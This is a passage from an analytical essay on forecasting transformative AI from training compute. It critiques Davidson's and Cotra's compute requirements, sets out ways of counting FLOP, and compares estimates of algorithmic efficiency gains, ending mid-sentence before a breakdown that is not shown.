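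The requirement for AGI limits how large the gap can be. In 2022 the largest training run used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, so with a median requirement of 10^36 the gap could not exceed 11.5 OOMs. Davidson also doubted that even 10^27 FLOP would be enough for 20% of tasks, which lowers the limit to nine. Within it, he relies on several comparisons:

| Comparison | Reasoning | Gap it suggests |
|---|---|---|
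| GPT-2 and GPT-3 | The improvement took about 2.5 OOMs. Two more like it might lead from 20% of language tasks to all of them, and a better split between model size and data would make each one cheaper | About 4 OOMs |
| Language benchmarks | On extrapolated trends, models master the hardest tests 4 to 5 OOMs after the easiest. Better training would narrow this, but real jobs vary more than tests do | About 5 OOMs |
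| Go | Going from intermediate amateur to the best in the world takes 4 to 9 doublings of compute | 1 to 3 OOMs |
| Human brains | A brain 10% larger might add 4.5 IQ points, so one ten times larger might add about 110. A model ten times larger takes up to 100 times the compute to train | 1 to 2 OOMs |
| Length of tasks | If the easy tasks need training on ten-second problems and the hard ones on month-long problems, training needs far more compute | More than 5 OOMs |

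The brain comparison is the weakest. It equates AI that can do 20% of tasks with a person with an IQ of 45, but Davidson points out that such a person couldn't multiply seven-digit numbers, which a calculator can do. AI is much better at some tasks than at others, so it should be able to automate the easy ones long before the hard ones. He makes the same point with AlphaStar and GPT-1, which had similar numbers of parameters, though AlphaStar took about 20,000 times as much compute to train.

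There is also a practical reason to expect a smaller gap. Suppose every job consists of 90 small tasks drawn from the same pool of 100, and it isn't worth reorganising a job until AI can do 80 of its tasks. AI could then improve for years with little visible effect before almost every job became automatable at about the same time.

Astral Codex Ten calls all this "hand-wavy", which seems fair. Four OOMs is a compromise between the brain comparison and the evidence from language models, and none of the evidence directly measures how much paid work a given amount of compute can automate. Davidson would guess a gap of two or three OOMs if AGI needed only 10^30 FLOP, and five or six if it needed 10^38 or more.

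### Filling in the other percentages

To simulate gradual automation, Davidson needs a compute figure for every share of tasks, but he has estimates for only two. To fill in the rest, his model divides the gap between those two into seven equal steps on a logarithmic scale and places 50% of tasks four steps below AGI, 20% seven steps below, 10% eight and a half, and 5% nine and a half. It interpolates linearly between these points on the same scale.

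The middle column below uses his best guesses. The right-hand column multiplies the compute needed for the hardest tasks by a thousand and leaves the estimate for the easiest 20% unchanged.

| Share of tasks AI can perform | AGI at 10^36 FLOP, gap of 4 OOMs | AGI at 10^39 FLOP, gap of 7 OOMs |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10^36 | 10^39 |
| 50% | 10^33.7 | 10^35 |
| 20% | 10^32 | 10^32 |
| 10% | 10^31.1 | 10^30.5 |
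| 5% | 10^30.6 | 10^29.5 |

The bottom row makes little sense. The forecaster has learned only that the hardest tasks are harder than expected, but the formula cuts the compute needed to automate the easiest 5% of tasks by a factor of about 12. This also changes the forecast dates, because Davidson assumes that investment surges once AI can perform 6% of tasks. With the figures in the right-hand column, the surge comes about two and a half years earlier.

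This problem is more serious than the doubts about Go and brain sizes, because it remains whatever gap one chooses. Davidson expects the distance from about 1% to 20% to be at least roughly as large as that from 20% to 100%, but with his best guesses the formula makes it only half as large. This weakens one possible defense of the formula, that if tasks are spread out above 20%, they are probably spread out below it as well. A forecaster could instead set the lower percentages relative to the 20% figure, so that new evidence about the hardest tasks wouldn't change them.

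The upper rows matter more for a definition of TAI. A tenfold rise in output requires automating 54% to 90% of tasks, which corresponds to between 10^33.9 and 10^35.5 FLOP on Davidson's best guesses. Uncertainty about how automation affects output therefore makes the threshold uncertain by about 1.6 orders of magnitude, even if everyone agrees on the compute needed for each task.

### Whether the definition changes the estimate

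A different target may not lead to a different estimate, though the discussion so far assumes it would. Epoch AI raises this doubt in a footnote to its summary of Cotra's report. Cotra bases her estimate on biological anchors, such as the compute a brain uses in a lifetime or the compute needed to train a network comparable to the brain. Epoch AI thinks she would have used the same anchors with somewhat different definitions of TAI, because the anchors largely determine the estimate.

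Karnofsky's use of the report supports this. His target is the automation of research and Cotra's is a growth rate, yet he presents her forecast as the most informative one for his purposes. The anchors, such as the number of operations a brain performs by age 32, are the same whether the forecast is about research or world product.

Davidson adds one OOM to Cotra's distribution because AGI is harder than TAI, raising the median from 10^35 to 10^36 FLOP. He explains this in a note, though he describes the two distributions as the same. He doesn't derive the size of the adjustment, but it fits the rest of his model fairly well. On the formula above, 10^35 FLOP would be enough for AI that can perform about 78% of cognitive tasks, which is within the range needed for a tenfold rise in output.

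The definition also affects Cotra's own estimate, because she has to judge how long the model must work before anyone can tell whether it did well, and longer tasks take more compute to learn. Her central figures are about 10^32 FLOP for short tasks and 10^37 FLOP for long ones. A forecaster interested in an automated coder could reasonably give more weight to short tasks, because a computer can test many programs within seconds. That could lower the median by several orders of magnitude, even with the same anchors.

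Epoch AI is therefore right about the choice of anchors, but the weights should depend on the target. Forecasters who borrow Cotra's distribution for a new target seldom change them. Her median date is best read as a date for AI roughly comparable to the brain. Whether such an AI would automate research or make the economy grow by 30% a year is a separate question, and a forecaster who uses her date for either outcome is assuming that it needs the same compute as brain-comparable AI.

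The choice between broad targets makes little difference, since moving from TAI to AGI adds one order of magnitude to a distribution that spans 22. But the unadjusted figure is probably much too high for an automated coder.

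## What is counted as compute

A figure such as 10^36 FLOP has a definite meaning only if forecasters agree on what counts as one operation and which operations belong to training. Disagreements about where training begins and ends can change a total by a factor of several hundred, compared with a factor of two or three for most disagreements about the unit.

### Number formats

Computers store each number as a fixed-length string of binary digits, or bits. A 32-bit number has about seven significant decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three. Neural networks still work when the arithmetic is less precise, so developers have moved most training from 32 bits to 16, and some of it to 8. Halving the number of bits typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission. For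 the same number of operations, a model trained at 32 bits is only marginally better than one trained at 16.

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of AI models, counts an operation as one FLOP regardless of its number format, and a combined multiplication and addition as two. US export controls multiply a chip's speed by the number of bits, so a chip that doubles its speed by halving the bits keeps the same rating. Epoch's count suits forecasting better because halving the bits gives a developer nearly the same model in half the machine time, and the forecast then shows that gain as cheaper operations.

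According to *Transformative AI and Compute*, Cotra describes in her forecast how operations per dollar could rise about 144-fold in 20 years, with a factor of six coming from chips designed for deep learning, partly through lower precision. But going from 8 bits to 1 allows only three more halvings, a gain of at most eightfold. A forecaster who extends a price trend from the years when training moved to 16 and then 8 bits is therefore assuming continued gains from a source that will soon run out.

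The gain from lowering precision may run out before 1 bit, because an operation on very low-precision numbers may contribute less to training. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support 4-bit arithmetic, but the Institute for Progress's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* found no evidence yet that developers were using the chips' advanced low-precision features at scale, though it said some might in 2026.

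At the extreme, a design called BitNet replaces most multiplications with operations on single bits. Erben and colleagues calculate that this could reduce the usual estimate of a model's compute by a factor of 38. They base that factor on the energy each operation uses, so the adjusted estimate is no longer a count of operations. If a forecaster used it, the compute requirement would appear to fall by 1.6 orders of magnitude, even though the computer still had to process every parameter.

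### Advertised speed and achieved speed

A chip's advertised peak is the speed it would reach if it never had to wait. In practice, chips wait for data from their own memory, for results from other chips on the network, and for calculations that have to finish before the next ones can start. A training run's utilisation is the share of the peak that it achieves.

Cotra's assumption of about one-third utilisation is reasonable. Epoch AI puts large training runs at 30–50%, and *Estimating training compute of Deep Learning models* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues) recommends assuming 30% for large language models and 40% for other models. Erben and colleagues give a wider range of 20–60%. If developers achieved 50% instead of a third, they would get 1.5 times as much compute for their money, which would move the forecast date by about four months if effective compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year. Even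 perfect utilisation would only triple the compute.

Some advertised speeds also assume sparsity, meaning that many of the parameters are zero and the chip can skip them. Nvidia's chips can run up to twice as fast if half of the parameters in each small group are zero. Developers who train without these zeros never reach that speed, so a forecaster who starts from the higher figure will overestimate their compute by a factor of two.

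Better software can raise utilisation without changing the mathematics, for instance by moving data between memory and processor less often. The training run then takes the same number of operations but less time and money, so the forecast should count the gain as a lower cost per operation. If a forecaster measures algorithmic progress by the money needed to reach a given performance, that measure already includes this gain and the savings from lower precision. Adding them to the hardware trend as well would count them twice. Measuring algorithmic progress in FLOP avoids this double counting.

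### Two ways to count a training run

Outsiders can estimate the compute of a training run from the hardware or from the model:

**training compute = number of chips × peak speed × time × utilisation**

**training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens**

Tokens are the words and fragments of words that a language model processes. The six in the second formula is the sum of two operations per parameter to process each token and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters.

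Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because Meta published unusually many details. Erben and colleagues use the second formula to put its compute at 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which corresponds to 15.6 trillion tokens. Meta used 16,384 H100s, each with a peak of about 10^15 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, and reported a utilisation of 38–43%. The hardware column below is based on 40% utilisation and 75 days of training, since runs of this kind usually last two to four months.

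| | From the model | From the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 16,384 chips, 75 days, 40% utilisation |
| Calculation | 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) | 16,384 × 10^15 × (6.48 × 10^6 seconds) × 0.4 |
| Result | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP |

A more detailed calculation, which includes the extra work of processing long texts, gives 4.06 × 10^25. The close match with the hardware column is weak evidence, because the 75 days are an assumption. Better evidence comes from Erben and colleagues, who find that the two estimates differ by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models that have both.

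Each method has its own typical mistake. With the formula, it is including all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only those active for a given token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion at a time, this makes the total 20 times too high. With the hardware method, the usual mistake is a bad guess at the utilisation or number format. Epoch AI's guide gives the example of MedBERT, a medical language model whose developers reported the chip and the training time but not the kind of arithmetic used, which leaves the estimate uncertain by a factor of four.

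These errors are small for a forecast that spans 22 orders of magnitude. Secrecy is a larger problem, because it often makes compute estimates least certain for the most advanced models, which forecasters most want to know about. Epoch AI's 90% range extends a factor of three in either direction for its best-documented estimates, and a factor of about 31 for its most speculative ones. Its GPT-4 estimate is in the speculative group because it relies on second-hand reports of the hardware and training time.

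When there is too little information for either formula, Epoch AI sometimes infers a model's compute from its test scores. It warns researchers to exclude these estimates when they study how scores depend on compute, since the result would be circular.

### Chip-equivalents

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* converts chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of an H100. It puts the total capacity of AI chips worldwide at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. These amounted to 2 million H100-equivalents, or about 2.5 per chip.

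To turn this measure into training compute, a forecaster has to choose a number format, a utilisation and a duration. The Colossus 2 data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents, could perform about 4 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, assuming 16-bit arithmetic, Cotra's utilisation and a single training run that uses the whole centre. With 8-bit arithmetic, the total would be about twice as high.

The measure also leaves out memory. The H200 has 141 GB and the H100 only 80 GB, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* groups them together because their specifications are otherwise similar and Nvidia doesn't publish separate sales figures. Memory matters most for inference. A model has to read its parameters from memory again to generate each new token, so the processor is often idle while it waits for data. This helps explain how the capacity to run AI agents could grow much faster than 8-bit computing capacity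 over the same year.

The count also leaves out the networks that connect chips. A million chips in separate buildings can run models for users about as well as a million chips in one place, but they are far less useful for a single training run.

The number of chips is itself an estimate. Epoch AI's sales model gives 2.54 million Blackwell chips shipped by October 2025, about 15% fewer than the 3 million that Nvidia's chief executive claimed. This error is modest, and H100-equivalents are good enough for estimating the world's supply of compute, though less suitable for predicting what a particular data centre can train.

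### Where training begins and ends

Forecasters usually count only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* describes the usual measure as the operations needed to train the final version of the system, and Cotra's requirement uses the same measure.

**Experiments and failed runs.** Developers use a lot of compute on experiments and failed runs that never become part of the finished model. Erben and colleagues would leave these out, because they contribute more to the field's general knowledge than to any one model. A forecaster can also leave them out if the spending figure covers only the final run, as Cotra's does. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer uses a fifth of its development compute on the final run. A forecaster who compared Cotra's requirement with all of the development compute would overestimate the available compute fivefold.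 If available compute grows by 0.5 OOMs a year, they would predict TAI about 1.4 years too early.

Leaving out experiments is less reasonable if developers need several attempts at full scale. A developer that succeeds only on the tenth attempt, for example, needs enough compute for all ten. Published estimates of the compute requirement seldom account for repeated attempts. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) describes a dataset of the compute that leading developers use for research, training and inference. Such data could show what share of their compute goes to experiments.

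Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. Erben and colleagues would exclude the compute used to generate this text if other developers could reuse the text, and would count that compute if the text is useful only for the model being trained. Under their rule, a small model that learns from a large one's answers can appear to have taken very little compute to train.

This rule is defensible for regulators but poor for forecasting the first TAI system. If a small model can become transformative only by imitating a larger model, somebody must have trained the larger one first. The forecaster should add the compute for both, or check whether the larger one was already transformative. The training histories of such models are hard to separate. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developer DeepSeek built an early version of its reasoning model R1 on the older V2.5, trained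 V3 partly on that version's outputs, and then built R1 on V3.

AGI as Davidson defines it may consist of many systems working together. Erben and colleagues wouldn't add up the training compute of models that only work together, because doing so doesn't change their parameters. But a forecaster using Davidson's definition has to include the training compute of every model, since the developer needs all of them.

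**Simulated environments.** A model that learns by acting needs an environment to act in, such as a game, and running that environment also takes compute. Cotra leaves this compute out. She reasons that presenting text to a model takes almost none, and that a video game takes roughly as much as the model playing it, so including the game would only double the total. Leaving out the environment is harder to defend in her estimate based on repeating evolution, because nobody knows how detailed an environment must be for intelligence to evolve in it. If simulating the environment takes a thousand times as much compute as simulating the animals' brains, that estimate is three orders of magnitude too low.

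The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so regulators, like forecasters, must decide which compute to count. But regulators need a rule that selects the right models for scrutiny and that companies can follow, so they may reasonably leave out compute that a forecast should include.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model generates attempts, then the developer scores them and adjusts the model. Counting only the adjustment can miss most of the compute. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, according to Erben and colleagues. Leaving out the games would make the total more than 500 times too low.

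The usual formula for a language model's training compute omits the compute used to generate training data. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six. If the developer generates ten answers of equal length and trains on only one, the total is 20 + 6 = 26 operations per parameter for each token used in training, of which the formula counts only six.

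In reinforcement learning, generating and judging answers can take much longer than updating the model being trained. *Beyond Repeated Sampling* (2026) trains a small model to suggest ideas that help a second, fixed model solve problems. To score the suggestions for a single problem, the method needs 1,024 answers and 1,024 judgements of those answers. In a typical training step of 413 seconds, generating and judging the answers took about 94% of the time, and updating the small model took about 10 seconds. The method generates unusually many answers, and time is only a rough measure of the number of operations. But the example shows why forecasters can't estimate the compute used in reinforcement learning from the size of the trained model and the amount of training text.

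Few developers publish the share of compute they use after pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. In 2025, Erben and colleagues found detailed information only from DeepSeek, which used about 20% of R1's training compute for these later stages. They estimated that an older method, training Llama 3.1 to imitate good answers, took about 1% of that model's compute.

The share of training compute used after pretraining may have grown since. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5 took less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, because OpenAI focused on further training for a smaller model. Even if the later stages used as much compute as pretraining, leaving them out would only halve the total, an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude. The error becomes serious if reinforcement learning uses most of the compute, as it did for AlphaGo Zero.

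A FLOP of reinforcement learning also isn't worth a fixed number of FLOP of pretraining. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), researchers pretrained models of ten sizes with between 6.5 × 10^16 and 6.5 × 10^19 FLOP, then taught them to solve puzzles from worked examples. Among models of the same size, those with more pretraining consistently did better after this second stage. The researchers conclude that more pretraining gives reinforcement learning a stronger starting point. Today's largest models are trained with millions of times more compute, so the pattern may not hold at that scale. If it does, a requirement given as one total is incomplete unless it specifies how developers divide the compute between the stages.

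### Trading training for inference

Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by using more compute on each question, for example by having the model write out a long chain of reasoning or produce many answers and pick the best. A model trained with less compute can sometimes match a better one this way, so several combinations of training and inference compute may produce the same ability.

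The table shows three invented combinations that perform a task equally well. The last three columns give the total compute for training and use.

| Training FLOP | FLOP per task | Total for a million tasks | Total for a billion tasks | Total for 10 trillion tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^28 | 10^15 | 10^28 | 10^28 | 2 × 10^28 |
| 10^27 | 10^16 | 10^27 | 1.01 × 10^27 | 1.01 × 10^29 |
| 10^26 | 10^18 | 1.01 × 10^26 | 1.1 × 10^27 | 10^31 |

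For a million tasks, the developer should choose the smallest training run. For 10 trillion, the largest run uses the least compute in total, because the compute saved across all the tasks exceeds the extra compute used in training. Thus 10^26, 10^27 and 10^28 are all correct answers to how much training compute the task requires.

Cotra and Davidson each get a single training requirement partly because they fix inference compute at about 10^16 FLOP/s. If a developer could accept a system that used a hundred times as much compute to do the same work, less training might be enough. Such a system would show that AI *can* do the work, but replacing millions of workers with it would take a hundred times as many chips. Davidson's distinction between performing a task and fully automating it therefore affects the training requirement too, and forecasters should state how much inference compute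 they assume.

The trade has limits. Producing a thousand answers helps only if something can recognise the right one, which is easy when the answer is a computer program with tests and hard when it is a business strategy. More attempts also don't help if the model never produces a right answer.

It is also unclear how far developers will shift their compute towards inference. Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models* argues that reasoning models probably won't much change the balance between compute for developing models and compute for serving customers, since earlier innovations generally didn't. Hardware trends, however, suggest a shift towards inference. If the capacity for running agents keeps outgrowing 8-bit compute as fast as Epoch AI found, inference will become cheaper relative to training by a factor of about 1.8 a year, which would make the bottom row of the table more attractive.

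### What reasoning models gained

In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the gain. They first fitted a curve relating the pretraining compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their scores on a test. They then used the curve to estimate how much pretraining compute GPT-4o would have needed to match the score of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model and GPT-4o's likely successor. On a set of difficult science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from no gain to a hundredfold gain, with a central value of about ten.

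The additional training probably took less than 20% of the original compute, but using the models took a lot of compute. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet generated two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 10 to 20 times as many again when it reasoned at length.

Ho and Berg also compared Claude 3.7 with and without extended reasoning, and found that the new training and the longer reasoning contributed roughly equally, so each was worth about a factor of three. A forecaster who holds inference compute per task fixed should credit reasoning models with a factor of about three. Even that is slightly generous, because Claude 3.7 wrote more tokens than its predecessor even without extended reasoning. A forecaster who allows any amount of inference can use the full factor of ten. The difference is about half an order of magnitude, or one year in a forecast where effective compute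 grows by half an order of magnitude a year.

The estimate is rough because outsiders don't know for certain which reasoning model developers built from which earlier model, and Ho and Berg had few models to fit their curves to. They also ignored other improvements in pretraining, which they think may have made them underestimate the gain. A developer also might not have been able to use ten times the pretraining compute, since there may not be enough text for a run that large.

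More controlled evidence supports the claim that reasoning can substitute for size. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) compares models trained on answers that include the reasoning with models trained on answers alone. On open-ended mathematics problems, a reasoning model with 3 billion parameters scored higher than a 14-billion-parameter model trained on answers alone. However, this result compares the models by size, and the smaller model's compute advantage shrinks as its answers get longer.

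The gain also depends on the task. Ho and Berg found almost no improvement on about 10% of the tests they examined, and the largest improvement in fields such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. Most tests consist of such tasks, so the average probably overstates the gain for ordinary work. A factor of ten may be fair for an automated coder, but these tests are weak evidence that the same factor applies to an AI that runs a company or directs a research programme, where nobody may know for months whether a decision was right.

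## Converting compute from one year to another

Counting the operations in a training run gives its physical compute. To compare the run with a requirement that assumes 2020 algorithms, a forecaster must multiply that count by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since 2020. Published estimates of that gain range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. Compounded over six years, the lowest and highest estimates differ by more than nine orders of magnitude. They differ partly because of measurement error and partly because they measure different things.

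### The compute-equivalent gain

Researchers express an improvement in method as a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the compute needed to match an old one. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, define it in a form that lets the factor vary. Take an old method *A*, a new method *A′* and a measure of performance. The gain is the function *f* for which

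**A trained with compute C performs as well as A′ trained with compute C / f(C)**

"Method" here means the architecture, the split between model size and data, and everything else except the amount of compute. If *f*(10^22) is 10, the new method needs 10^21 FLOP to do what the old one does with 10^22.

To calculate effective compute, the forecaster inverts the same relation. If a developer spends physical compute *P* on the new method, the forecaster solves *C*/*f*(*C*) = *P* for *C*, the compute that the old method would have needed. If *f* is a constant *g*, then *C* = *g* × *P*, which is the multiplication in the forecasting identity.

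Suppose instead, with invented numbers, that *f* is 10 when *C* is 10^22 and 100 when *C* is 10^26. A developer spends 10^24 FLOP on the new method. A forecaster who knows only the small-scale factor would call this 10^25 effective FLOP, but the right answer is 10^26, because 10^26 divided by 100 is 10^24. The forecaster could still read the conversion off a curve, but algorithmic efficiency would depend on spending and chips as well as the year. A forecast in which spending levels off would therefore also need slower growth in algorithmic efficiency.

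Differences between tasks cause a worse problem. If the new method multiplies effective compute by 100 in mathematics and by 2 in translation, the same training run has two values of effective compute, and neither is the right one to compare with a requirement for TAI. Effective compute is therefore well defined only if *f* is the same at every *C* and for every task. Forecasters assume that *f* is roughly constant, and most of the measurements below depend on the same assumption.

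### Image classifiers, 2012 to 2019

Hernandez and Brown measured the gain at a single level of performance, AlexNet's. The compute needed to reach it fell 44-fold over seven years, halving about every 16 months, which is a gain of 1.68-fold a year.

This design requires no extrapolation, because somebody actually trained every model to the target. Its weakness is that the result depends on which target is chosen. An easier target would make the newer methods look less valuable, since the older networks could have reached it with a little more compute. If the target were harder, the older networks might have needed arbitrary amounts of compute, and the estimate would attribute nearly all the progress to algorithms. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) calculates that the estimated pace could vary by around a factor of ten depending on the target.

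They avoid the single threshold by fitting a statistical model to the published results of many image classifiers, and estimate a halving time of 9 months. Their 95% interval is 4 to 25 months, which includes Hernandez and Brown's figure.

They also mention an experiment in which the gain seems to have been less than one. In 2022, Andrej Karpathy took a digit-reading network that Yann LeCun and colleagues had built in 1989 and tried replacing it with a miniature Vision Transformer, a much more modern design, using the same compute. The transformer performed badly. Some methods are better only above a certain scale, and a researcher working at the scale of 1989 would have been right to reject this one.

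### Language models, 2012 to 2023

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues, in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They collected results for hundreds of published models and fitted a scaling law that improves with time. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, writes it as follows, for a model with *N* parameters and *D* tokens of training data:

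**error = E + a / (q_N × N)^α + b / (q_D × D)^β**

*E* is the error that no model can remove, and *a*, *b*, α and β are constants. The two *q* terms measure how efficiently the method uses parameters and data. The study assumes that both grow exponentially over time and depend on nothing else. On this assumption, the compute needed to reach a given error halved about every eight months, or fell nearly threefold a year. Gundlach and colleagues put the total reduction from 2012 to 2023 at 22,000-fold.

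Whitfill objects that the model gives every developer the same algorithmic quality in any given year. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work, which can bias the estimate of algorithmic progress. If the developers with the best methods also gather the most data, the fit attributes some of their success to data and understates algorithmic progress. If they stop gathering data early because they are already ahead, the fit overstates it. In simulations with a true rate of 45% a year, the method returned 16.5% when data and the hidden part of algorithmic quality had a correlation of 0.5, and 93% when the correlation was −0.5. The exact numbers depend on how much he assumes quality varies between developers.

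Whitfill has one piece of evidence that the 2024 study overstates the rate of progress. Experiments that hold the method fixed put β at about 0.37, but the study puts it at about 0.04. The rate is a ratio with β in the denominator, so a first guess is that the study's rate is about nine times too high.

This correction has a large effect because it applies to an exponential growth rate. If it held for the whole estimate, a threefold annual gain would shrink to about 13% a year, and the total gain would shrink from 22,000-fold to about 3-fold. That is almost certainly too low, since Gundlach and colleagues find a larger gain in experiments with tiny models. Whitfill also says that the exponents could differ for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributes the difference to the size of the models in its data. His argument is a good reason to distrust the 22,000-fold estimate, but it doesn't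 provide a better one.

### Frontier progress and catch-up

More recent estimates use test scores instead of prediction error, so they capture some of the improvement from later stages of training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

**capability = k × log(training compute) + b**

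where *b* stands for the quality of the method. To estimate *k*, they needed models that differed in compute but not in method, and they had enough data for only three families, the first three generations of Meta's LLaMA that suited the purpose, with four models in each. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. Dividing the second number by the first and taking the exponential gives a factor of about 6, so the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year.

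The estimate depends heavily on the choice of model family. LLaMA 2 alone gives a factor of 4 and LLaMA 3.1 alone a factor of 20, and including statistical error widens the range to 1 to 50. Ho and colleagues point out that a new method might change *k* as well as *b*, in which case the gain would depend on scale. They lacked the data to test this and assumed that the gain does not depend on scale.

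Aaron Scher, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), reports much faster progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). Using data from 2023 to 2025, he took a series of scores on a combined index of ten benchmarks. For each score, he fitted a line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. The compute needed to reach a given score falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year in an average that gives more weight to scores with better data.

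Some of the lines are unreliable. The line for a score of 45 shows compute falling 30,000-fold a year, partly because it begins with xAI's Grok 3, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with much less compute about a week later, too soon for better algorithms to explain the difference. When a commenter objected that the result depended heavily on Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, Scher removed both and still got a median of 16-fold a year and an average of 44-fold. Taking other evidence into account, he estimates 20-fold a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

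Scher measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can reach an ability with less compute once somebody has first reached it. Forecasters need a different measure, frontier progress, for effective compute. Measuring it requires knowing how an old method would have performed at a scale that nobody tried, which Scher notes is a counterfactual. If somebody had trained a giant model in 2012, we would now be measuring catch-up with that model instead.

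Catch-up should usually be faster than progress at the frontier, because followers can learn from the leader. In distillation, for example, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the abilities of the language model BERT and took 3% as much compute to train. This saving was possible only because BERT already existed. The first TAI system will have no transformative predecessor to copy, so a forecaster should not use the catch-up rate to convert its training compute from one year to another. That rate is more useful for predicting how soon a second developer could follow.

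Scher's figures also omit the compute used after pretraining, and they compare reasoning models at their highest effort with older models that hardly reasoned. Some of the apparent saving in training compute therefore comes from using more compute at inference.

In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho gives tenfold a year as his best guess for progress in training, including the later stages, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. That rate implies that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, which appeared almost six years apart, differ in efficiency by a factor of about a million, which he finds hard to accept because their designs are fairly similar. He thinks that better data and gains that grow with scale explain much of the difference. Either explanation would change how forecasters can use the tenfold estimate.

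### Better data

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, separated the two sources of improvement by experiment. They took a published training recipe and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained small models on different combinations of the two. The recipes ranged from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an openly documented model. The earliest text came from pages that Reddit users linked to, and the latest was UltraFineWeb, a carefully filtered selection from the whole web. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, most of them multiple-choice.

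At 10^19 FLOP, newer text reduced the compute needed for a given score 12-fold, and newer recipes reduced it 3.7-fold. Together they reduced it about 15-fold over the six years, or 1.57-fold a year, which is less than the 44-fold total if the gains had multiplied. Patel and Han describe the two sources as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect to a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores, but effects that add up in test scores need not multiply in compute.

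Beren Millidge argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of the gains came from better data. He also saw signs that algorithms had recently begun to contribute more, for instance in reinforcement learning.

If this is right, a forecaster has to decide whether "2020 algorithms" includes 2020 data. It seems natural to count a better way of filtering text as part of the algorithms, because it is knowledge. Answers that a company has paid experts to write are more like a purchased input. Either choice works as long as the forecaster treats data the same way in the requirement and the conversion factor.

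Gains from data also depend heavily on the task. In Patel and Han's experiment, training on the Pile gave much worse results than training on the older text from Reddit links. The Pile includes scientific papers, computer code and legal opinions, which probably help little with multiple-choice questions in plain English. The order might well be reversed on a programming test. A forecaster estimating the gain for an AI that does scientific research can't learn much from either result.

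Patel and Han expect filtering to matter less in large models, which need a lot of text and have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. They also note that most of the collections they tested were selected from the same web archive. Developers can filter a fixed stock of text only so far, so extrapolating this part of the trend over decades would be unreliable.

### Gains that grow with scale

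Gundlach and colleagues tried to account for the 22,000-fold gain by testing individual innovations. In a Transformer of only 3.6 million parameters, they replaced one component at a time with an older version and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same error. Few of the changes made much difference. A newer activation function, the simple formula that a network applies between its layers, reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of marking word positions reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and the choice of optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters, changed it by a factor of 1.67.

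Gundlach and colleagues compared the whole modern Transformer with an LSTM, the kind of network that most language models used before 2017. At this small scale, the Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute, whereas multiplying the gains from the separate tests would have given 21.7. They suggest an analogy to explain the gap. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in the Model T, so testing it there exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed. Adding published estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of dividing text into tokens brings the total gain to about 76, far below 22,000.

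They then trained Transformers and LSTMs of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. The removable part of the error fell as a power of compute for both, with an exponent of 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Because the exponents differ, the gain is not constant. If the old method's exponent is *a* and the new method's is *b*, the gain is proportional to the new method's compute raised to the power *b*/*a* − 1. Here that power is about 0.39, so the Transformer's advantage grows about 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in its training compute. In the experiments, the advantage was 7.9-fold at one level of error and 29-fold at a lower one.

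Extending the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a typical budget for notable models in 2023, gives this breakdown:

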